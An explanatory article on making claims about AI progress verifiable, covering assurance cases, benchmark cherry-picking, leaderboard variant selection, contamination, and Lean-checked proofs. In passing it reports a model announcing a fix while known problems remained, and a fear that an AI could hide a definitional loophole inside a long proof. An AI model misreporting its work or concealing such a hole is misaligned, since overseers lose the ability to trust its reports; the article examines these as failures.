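# Verifiable claims about AI development: why unchecked claims of progress undermine trust

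## What makes a claim about AI verifiable?

A claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is verifiable if it is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false, and if people outside the company that made it can get that evidence. AI companies claim, for example, that a model solves some share of a set of programming problems, that a chatbot does not keep its users' conversations, or that the company tests for dangerous abilities before a release. An outsider with a laptop can check some of these claims in an afternoon. Checking others requires records that only the company holds, and a few are too vague for any record to settle.

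### The 2020 report

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the complaint that more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms for more AI developers*, the announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lead author Haydn Belfield spoke of "a crisis of trust in AI development" but offered no measurement of it. The paper's proposed remedy is for companies to make statements that other people can check.

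Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They refer to likelihood because they expect certainty about very little. Their sample claims vary widely in how well they can be checked. An inspector with the protocols and the access logs could test the claim "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified." The claim "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" can't be checked, because no finding would oblige the company to retract it.

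"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" gives examples of questions that four people might ask about AI. A user with sensitive documents asks whether she can check a machine-translation service's privacy guarantee. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to an autonomous vehicle's accident, and to know which standard the company's safety claims should meet. An academic asks how to do impartial research on large AI systems without industry's computing power. A developer asks whether competitors will follow best practices or cut corners. No single document would satisfy all four, because the user needs an answer before she uploads anything, the regulator needs a record after the crash, and the developer needs to know what competitors will do in the future.

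Airline passengers face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind it, rather than its publicity about safety. They concede in a footnote that recent crashes had shown even this arrangement to be imperfect. Passengers don't verify anything themselves. A claim can be verifiable for the public even if only a few specialists ever verify it, provided that the public has reason to rely on them.

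Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for making claims about AI development verifiable. People whom AI may harm, and those who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say. Users and policymakers can demand more of developers once claims are checkable. And without checks, rival developers may sacrifice safety for speed. The last two reasons are predictions, but the first is a moral claim that would hold even if verification changed nobody's behaviour.

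Their ten recommendations each concern a mechanism for producing evidence or for giving outsiders the means to assess it.

| Type | Mechanism | What it could give outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | An independent check that uses non-public information |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Flaws found by people who play the attacker |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Rewards for reporting flaws |
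| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | A common record of what has gone wrong |
| Software | Audit trails | A log from which to reconstruct an accident |
| Software | Interpretability research | Explanations of why a model gives the outputs it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical backing for a promise of privacy |
| Hardware | Security features in AI chips | Stronger evidence about privacy and security |
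| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Figures to set against a company's account of its projects |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | The means to rerun and stress-test industry's results |

Some of the same authors returned to audits in January 2026, with a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit gives.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that not every important claim can be verified. Narrow properties are easier to check than general ones, but people usually care about the general ones. For example, it is far easier to confirm a system's score on one safety metric than to confirm that the system is safe. A claim that can be checked may also go unchecked. And when a check exposes a false claim, the people harmed by it may lack the power to make anyone act, which is why Brundage and colleagues also want regulation.

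### Proof and trust

Verifying a claim means checking whether it is true, using whatever evidence suits it. A formal proof is much stricter, because a computer program can check every step, which makes the conclusion certain as long as the assumptions hold. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues judged formal methods for machine learning to be in their infancy. Real models were too large for the existing techniques, and nobody could write down most of the properties worth proving. One property that researchers could state was pointwise robustness, which means that a defined set of disturbances to one particular input will not cause the model to make an error. A proof of this for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover the next photograph, and there is no such formula for a broader property like driving safely.

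Trust, an attitude or judgement that people hold about a company, should likewise be separated from trustworthiness, which belongs to the company whatever people think of it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects "more trust" as a goal, giving the example of savers who had plenty of trust in the fraudster Bernard Madoff and gave him their money. Her aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she adds that attitudes can form without regard to evidence, so people are often suspicious of the trustworthy. A poll about trust in AI companies is therefore poor evidence of whether they deserve it.

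Brundage and colleagues use the word "trustworthy" narrowly, for a developer that routinely supplies sufficient evidence for its claims. A company could meet that standard by honestly documenting a product that nobody should have built. They accept this, and say that trustworthy development in the full sense also depends on the developer's values, redress for the people it affects, and the law. Verifiable claims can support calibrated trust, meaning confidence in a claim or a company that matches the strength of the evidence. Dismissing a well-documented result is therefore the same kind of mistake as believing a press release without evidence.

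### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers were organising such evidence into assurance cases long before AI companies took an interest. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim, through smaller claims, to evidence. It is usually called a safety case if the main claim is that something is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries followed.

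Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* is a common notation with three parts. A claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material used to support the claim, such as test results, design documents and operating history. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people tend to leave it out.

Suppose a translation service claims that no text from a customer's document remains on any machine an hour after it returns the translation. Three smaller claims might support this: the program deletes the text, the machines run only that program, and the backups contain no copies. The evidence could be the source code, a signed report from the chip about which software it is running (remote attestation), and an auditor's search of the backups. The smaller claims establish the main one only if text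 could survive nowhere else, so a sceptic should test that assumption. If a contractor's machines handle the overflow on busy days and keep the text, the main claim is false even though all the evidence is genuine.

The case for a claim should also include the evidence against it. A teaching page from the Alan Turing Institute describes a sales adviser who blames a product's failures on bad luck. The customer, who has two pieces of evidence against the product and has heard none in its favour, demands a refund.

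Having an assurance case proves little by itself. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 requires a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but it expressly sets no requirements for their quality. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected much of the method. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that AI safety cases are mostly started after the model exists. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the test flight is only one step.

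*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets a stricter standard for the main claim than many company announcements do. The claim must be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough in a given context, so "we tested it with the best techniques" does not qualify. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. One reason is that AI systems keep changing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and a change process managed by people, and that autonomous AI systems strain all three assumptions. A sensible response is to state in the claim what would make it expire. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the main claim identify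 the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, and that developers state which changes require a new check.

### Five kinds of claim

What counts as evidence depends on what the claim is about. Most claims about AI concern capability, the soundness of the system, the use of data, performance in real use, or the developer's conduct.

Capability means what a model can do under stated test conditions. Good evidence of capability is a result on tasks that were not in the model's training data, reported in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A finished product that others can inspect, such as a program or a mathematical proof, is even better evidence.

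Soundness concerns how well the developer built the system: whether it is secure, free of certain faults, and steady when its inputs vary. Evidence for soundness comes from design reviews, code analysis, red teams and, for the parts that allow it, formal proof. Brundage and colleagues cite an automated analysis of YOLO, a widely used image-recognition program. The analysis found places where missing checks could let the program load wrong but plausible weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), a fault that a good accuracy score doesn't rule out.

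Claims about data use cover both what went into a model's training and what a company does with its customers' information. Records of where the data came from, access logs and remote attestation all help verify these claims. So can a canary, a random string placed in data so that its later appearance in a model reveals training on that data. It is harder to verify a company's denial that it trained on certain data, because failing to find a canary is much weaker evidence than finding one.

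A claim about how well an AI system performs in real use needs evidence from real use, or from something demonstrably like it, such as incident records or failure counts on a fair sample of customers' requests. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of vendors who advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations). The vendors supported this claim about use by citing how they had built the tools, which is evidence about soundness. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

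The last kind of claim is about conduct, and includes promises such as testing before release or reporting harms. Audits, incident disclosures, computing records and staff who can speak freely can all provide evidence of what a company has done. For example, an auditor who sees that a company has much more computing power than its audited project used can ask what the rest was for. There is less to inspect for future conduct, mainly the company's past record and whatever contracts or laws bind it.

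Evidence of several kinds does not simply add up. Reynolds puts the point in symbols, where Warr(C) means that an inference C has enough support for its intended use:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Evidence for each of two inferences is not enough to justify chaining them together. Suppose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) shows how well a model answers legal questions when given the relevant text, and a law firm separately finds few errors in memos drafted with an AI tool and reviewed by its lawyers. Even if both findings are sound, they don't show that a good benchmark score leads to good memos, because the firm studied a tool combined with lawyer review, not a model alone.

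### A worked example

As it stands, nobody could refute the capability claim "Our model codes at expert level." *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a coding-agent benchmark from the company Surge AI, provides most of what the claim lacks for one model.

A verifiable claim about AI specifies the model version, the tasks and the rule for passing them. On one set of 60 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%, so a claim about "Claude" could mean either. Staff engineers (a rank well above senior at many software companies) wrote the tasks, and each is built around a point where a leading model had failed. This makes the tasks harder than an ordinary week's work, so 52.2% is not the share of an engineer's job that the model can do. The pass rule is also strict. More than half of the criteria that can fail an attempt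 test something other than working code, such as whether the agent reports honestly on its own work. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, failed one task after announcing "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 computer-security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.1% on an average single attempt and 79.2% if one success in four attempts is enough. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 99% (1 − (1 − 0.671)⁴). It is much lower because the failures cluster on the same tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also measures reliability, and finds that scores fall two- to threefold when a model must succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that reliability has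 improved more slowly than accuracy.

Heiner and colleagues gave each model three attempts per task and averaged them. That makes 180 attempts but only 60 separate tasks, so the margin of error depends on how alike the three attempts are. With p as the pass rate, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is 180 if the attempts behave independently and 60 if all three always agree. For Fable 5.2 this gives between about 7 and 13 percentage points either way.

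Nobody answered the agent's questions, and it had no web access. The failure rate is 47.8%. Heiner and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that hit the five-hour limit or crashed, whereas on *CWE-bench* an attempt that the model declines counts as a failure. Heiner and colleagues don't report the cost per task.

They also report no pass rate for human engineers, so the word "expert" is unsupported. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and found that 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers who cite an "expert" baseline to state the participants' field, the time they had and any important differences from the AI's test. Leaving out the comparison can also hide how capable a model is.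 Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models on six such tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) added the experts' scores and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

With the available figures filled in, the claim becomes:

> Claude Fable 5.2, running in Claude Code at its highest reasoning setting, passed 52.2% of 180 attempts on the sudo L7 leaderboard of November 2026. It attempted each of 60 tasks three times, without human help or web access. Staff-level engineers wrote the tasks around the failures of leading models. The cost per task and the human pass rate on the same tasks were not reported.

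This claim is much less quotable, but someone with access to the tasks and the model could show it to be wrong. To justify restoring "expert level", someone would have to give the same 60 tasks to staff engineers, with the same time limit and grading, and publish how many they pass.

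## How do announcements overstate AI progress?

Most misleading announcements about AI leave out facts rather than lie outright. A company can report a real test score and still give a false impression by omitting a detail readers need to verify the claim, such as which model took the test, how many attempts it had, how much people helped it, or how many other runs failed.

### Choosing the benchmark afterwards

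A company knows its benchmark results before it writes its announcement, so it can report only the ones that went well. Suppose two equally good models are tested on five benchmarks, and luck alone determines which one scores higher on each. The chance that each model leads on at least one is 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 94%. In that case, both companies can truthfully announce that their model beat its rival on at least one benchmark.

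The choice of which strength to emphasize matters more when the models really differ. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the model's strength in mathematics. Later that month *AI in math*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, ranked Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167. OpenAI's emphasis was accurate, but a firm looking for a model to write its software needed the software engineering comparison.

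A company can also revise its figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement with the live page. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, so for a while Astra appeared to hallucinate about a fifth as often as Sol instead of about a third. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Other edits favoured competitors, as when OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health benchmark by between one and two points.

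OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that its fixes gave the best estimate of what users could get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. A company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score, which is known as benchmaxxing, and they thought this was good for marketing. They also complained that OpenAI had not even published how many questions were in its hallucination test. Luck could easily explain a drop from 4.2% to 2% on 100 questions, but would be an unlikely explanation on 1,000. The reversals and the edits that helped Anthropic suggest haste as much as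 intent, but an outsider can't rule out either.

### Publishing the luckiest of many variants

Picking the best of several results creates a bias even if every result is honest. Suppose a company builds ten variants of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 1,200 on some leaderboard. Each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck typically moves it about 10 points up or down. The company publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so

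E[highest score] = 1,200 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,215

The published score is about 15 points too high on average, although nobody altered a measurement. The excess is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 points with 27. Collecting four times as many votes or test questions would halve both the standard error and the bias.

The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests in early 2025 to find models that developers were testing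 under aliases. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

Singh and colleagues could not see how Meta's 27 variants had scored, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead they ran their own experiment, submitting two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart and nine models ranked between them.

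Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error (roughly 20 points either way), so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish only the higher-scoring copy benefits from the noise. Arena also denied favouring anyone, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test this way. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

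The two sides disagree most about the size of the bias. Arena's simulation put it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points, half the figure in the calculation above. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent gains. A summary in their paper gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that such figures depend on how much spread the simulation assumes, and that they mix luck with real differences in quality. The second objection is a good one, because if one variant really is better, releasing it is good for users and its higher score is accurate. Only the part due to luck is an overstatement, and Arena's 11 points is a better estimate of that part than 100.

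Arena adds that new votes soon remove the effect of luck from a score. But companies want to quote their scores on launch day, when few of those votes exist. Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label.

### Testing one model and releasing another

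Meta's publicity for Llama 4 featured a different model from the one people could download. Meta had customised that model, listed on a leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

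Outsiders could measure the gap between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and the model it released. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a different version under the same name in April 2025. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and published the comparison in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) compared OpenAI's December score on the math benchmark FrontierMath with Epoch AI's test of the released model.

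| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | About 25% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computing power | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing power | 88% | 53% |

Nobody has shown any of these scores to be wrong. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had tuned the released model for chat and products, and that users would get less computing power than the preview had used. The ARC-AGI rows are only rough matches, since the April figures are for the model's low and medium reasoning settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible causes of the FrontierMath gap: better software around the model, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's). It is unclear how much each contributed, but 10% was the more useful number for a customer in April 2025.

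### Comparing many attempts with one

Companies can raise a model's score by using more computing power, either to let it reason for longer or to make many attempts and choose among the answers. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the o3 preview used 172 times as much computing power to get from 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's launch chart showed two results for o3, one below 10% and one of about 25%, without explaining the difference. The Decoder reported the higher result, 25.2%, as a massive jump over earlier models, which had scored about 2%. If the earlier models used less computing power, that difference accounts for some of the jump. Epoch later got a result of about 10%, close to the lower result on OpenAI's chart.

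OpenAI disclosed more about Astra in 2026, but the gap between settings was just as large. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark, with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools around a model). With the standard harness it scored 63%, which Forlini notes was still the best result of any public model. OpenAI's post gave 99.99%, with a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". The disclaimer honestly describes a best case, but it is misleading to compare that score with a rival's score from the standard harness.

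### Contamination

If a model's training data contained the test questions or answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems to prevent this contamination. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but 50, a holdout set for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finishing the holdout set after the o3 announcement. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor, and got that permission only shortly before the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was the sponsor, although the contract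 allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying.

Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the safeguard against training on the problems was a verbal agreement. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes a more telling remark from Epoch's lead mathematician, who acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% score.

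A little memorising would be enough to produce such a score. Suppose a model can really solve 10% of problems and has memorised 30 of the answers on a 180-problem test. If it also solves 10% of the other 150, it gets 45 right, which is 25%.

There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided o3's development at all. The released o3 also scored only about 10% on Epoch's 290 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to most of them, and a model trained on those solutions should have done much better. That score is weaker evidence about the December preview, which was a different model. Comparing a model's score on the holdout problems with its score on the rest would be a more direct check.

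Keeping test problems secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can be legitimate. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, including puzzles that ARC Prize had published for training, and ARC Prize then tested it on a separate set. But its score is not directly comparable with that of a model without such training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the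 model would make the same gain with human voters.

### Demonstrations, failures and human help

A successful demonstration shows that a system worked once. If an AI agent succeeds on one attempt in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Footage of one success can be genuine, but viewers can't tell from it how the other nine attempts went.

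In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, posted that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". The post drew more than 6 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Truell's wording was modest, but sceptics had little to test because nobody had defined what a working browser had to do.

In May, Google (2026) announced that its agents had built an operating system "from a single prompt" and that it could run the game Doom. The job took 93 subagents and would have cost $916.92 at Google's list prices. The post included a short video of the agents starting work.

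Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, called the post's single-prompt claim misleading. Halfway down the post, Google mentions that the prompting "ended up being many thousands of lines". The passage is about coordinating the agents, so these lines may be instructions for the seven types of agent rather than the request for an operating system. Either way, a reader of the headline claim would not expect so much input.

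Google also wrote that the system had no additional guidance or corrections from a human. Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defined human intervention, and did not report how many retries the project took or whether anyone restarted or approved anything by hand. Google did describe one earlier run that finished suspiciously fast because the agents were reading conversations left over from previous attempts. It added safeguards and started again. Google conceded that simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public code, but it did not say whether it checked the agents' work for copying. It also did not release the prompt, the agents' code or the logs.

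Rabanser and colleagues credit Google with publishing the experiment's cost, which many similar announcements omit. They also accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help. This conclusion is defensible, even though they found little to evaluate, because it is much weaker than Google's. It requires that the agents kept making progress, but not that they wrote good or original code. Google also gave subscribers to its $200-a-month plan access to the same agent set-up, so outsiders can try comparable tasks, though they can't repeat the original one exactly without the prompt.

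Leaving failures out of a score can matter as much as leaving them out of a written account. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the 63 missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%. The puzzles it answered also tended to be easier. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and warned readers not to rely on it. A less careful tester could have advertised 82% accuracy on completed tasks without writing anything false.

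### Stretching a narrow test into a general ability

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues against concluding that o3 reasons like a mathematician from its 25% score on the benchmark's hard problems, because some of the problems that models solved had turned out to be "unexpectedly idea-less and simple". If the next model scored 60%, the public could not tell whether it was slightly better or had reached the level of a researcher, because the problems were secret.

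The sceptics were right about the inference, but AI progress soon made many of their doubts about its abilities outdated. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require proofs. These results were much better evidence of mathematical reasoning than a percentage on a hidden test, because other people could read the proofs.

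Strong mathematical results don't show how good a model is at other work. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an *MIT Technology Review* column, reports the columnists' point that mathematics and programming are convenient fields for tuning models because computers can check the answers. Companies may therefore progress faster there than in fields where a good answer is a matter of judgement.

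### Incentives and replies

Forlini notes that topping a leaderboard helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers. OpenAI also had investors to think about, with a possible stock market listing in 2027. According to InternetUA, hundreds of mathematicians have signed a statement warning that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate.

Competition gives developers a reason to publish only their best scores. A Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think a company is unlikely to top the table twice in a week without testing several variants at once. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a developer that publishes a single unselected score will look about 15 points worse on average than an equally good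 rival that publishes the best of ten. Willison blames the leaderboard's rules, arguing that they actively encourage companies to game it by letting them hide their losing variants.

Independent tests should discourage exaggeration, but their results arrive late. Epoch published its result for o3 four months after OpenAI announced the model. By then, OpenAI had released a smaller model, o4-mini, that scored higher.

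Companies often reply that their results are preliminary. Google called its results "early" and listed features its operating system lacked, including sandboxing and hardware acceleration. Rabanser and colleagues agree that nobody should expect scientific rigour from what is effectively a press release. This is a fair defence of the body of Google's post, but a weaker defence of its title, "Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)".

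Security is another common reason for withholding details, and sometimes a good one. A full log of a successful cyberattack test could help real attackers, and publishing a benchmark's questions could let them end up in models' training data. But attackers probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how many questions a hallucination test had, or how many times Google's agents failed before they got Doom to run. When details are too dangerous to publish, a company can still show them to an outside tester in confidence.

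## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

In mathematics, an AI company can publish the achievement itself instead of a score or a video. If a model proves a theorem, outsiders can read the proof, and if the proof is formal, their computers can check it. That settles whether the theorem is true. But an announcement usually includes other claims that a proof checker doesn't test, such as that the result is new, that the model worked alone, or that the work was cheap. OpenAI announced mathematical results in October 2025, in summer 2026 and in September 2026, and each time people mostly argued about something other than whether the mathematics was correct.

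### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The statement of a theorem works like a specification that its proof has to meet. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a long proof therefore means checking that a very large number of small pieces fit together, which is tedious for people but easy for computers.

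Authors seldom write every piece of a proof by hand. They use tactics, which are commands such as `simp` (for "simplify") that search for the missing pieces. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Even if a tactic has a bug or an AI model wrote the proof carelessly, a false theorem could pass only if the kernel had a bug or the author had added a false assumption. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a step that the author has not proved. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is worth questioning.

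### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Take Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose that someone writing it in Lean types the condition on x as "x < 0" instead of "x > 0":

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : Nat) (hn : n > 2) (hx : x < 0) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n :=
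  absurd hx (Nat.not_lt_zero x)
```

The last line is the whole proof. Lean accepts it because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so no x is less than zero and the theorem covers no cases.

Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluids always have smooth solutions. In January 2026, Freeman asked Lean's discussion forum about David Budden's claim to have a Lean proof that they do (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, 2026). The forum's users found no working proof, but they examined the public Lean version of the problem that Budden was reportedly using. It defined a solution's lifetime as a real number and then required that number to equal infinity. No real number does, so a four-line proof showed that, under this definition, no smooth solution lasts forever. The users also noticed that the region containing the fluid could be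 the empty set, where every condition on the fluid holds automatically. One of them used this to prove that smooth solutions never break down either.

A simple test would have exposed the first fault. A fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest forever, so it should count as a smooth solution, but under the faulty definition it did not. Proving a few easy facts like this is a good way to check a definition before relying on it.

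One user feared that an AI model could find such a hole and hide it in a long, impressive-looking proof. Jason Rute, another user, worried about lesser theorems that nobody would bother to examine. He was not worried about famous problems, because the Lean community would quickly scrutinise any claimed solution and has tools for doing so, such as SafeVerify and lean4lean.

### Ten Erdős problems

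The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. The solutions GPT-5 found were already in published papers. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* later called a "brash claim".

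ChatGPT's search was useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed, even though he follows these problems closely. Futurism undersold this when it concluded that ChatGPT had apparently just copied someone else's homework. But readers thought the post meant that ChatGPT had proved the theorems itself. Lean could not have caught the mistake, though an email to Bloom would have. If OpenAI had translated all ten published proofs into Lean, the kernel would have accepted them, because the theorems were true.

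In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, showing that the company's models could do original mathematics. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood noted that the model had not credited very similar ideas already in the literature. She said this would be professional malpractice in a human who knew of the earlier work.

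### Astra's ten results

In summer 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, along with Lean files, from the model it later launched as GPT-6 Astra. Problems arose when specialists read the nearly 250-page paper and recognised some of the ideas.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two OpenAI results. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. The other showed that some groups (sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules) are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.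 Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI's press release originally said the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that the two earlier papers showed that work on soficity had not stalled, and OpenAI changed the wording. The original wording is defensible if read narrowly, since a paper can supply an ingredient for a solution without making progress on the problem itself.

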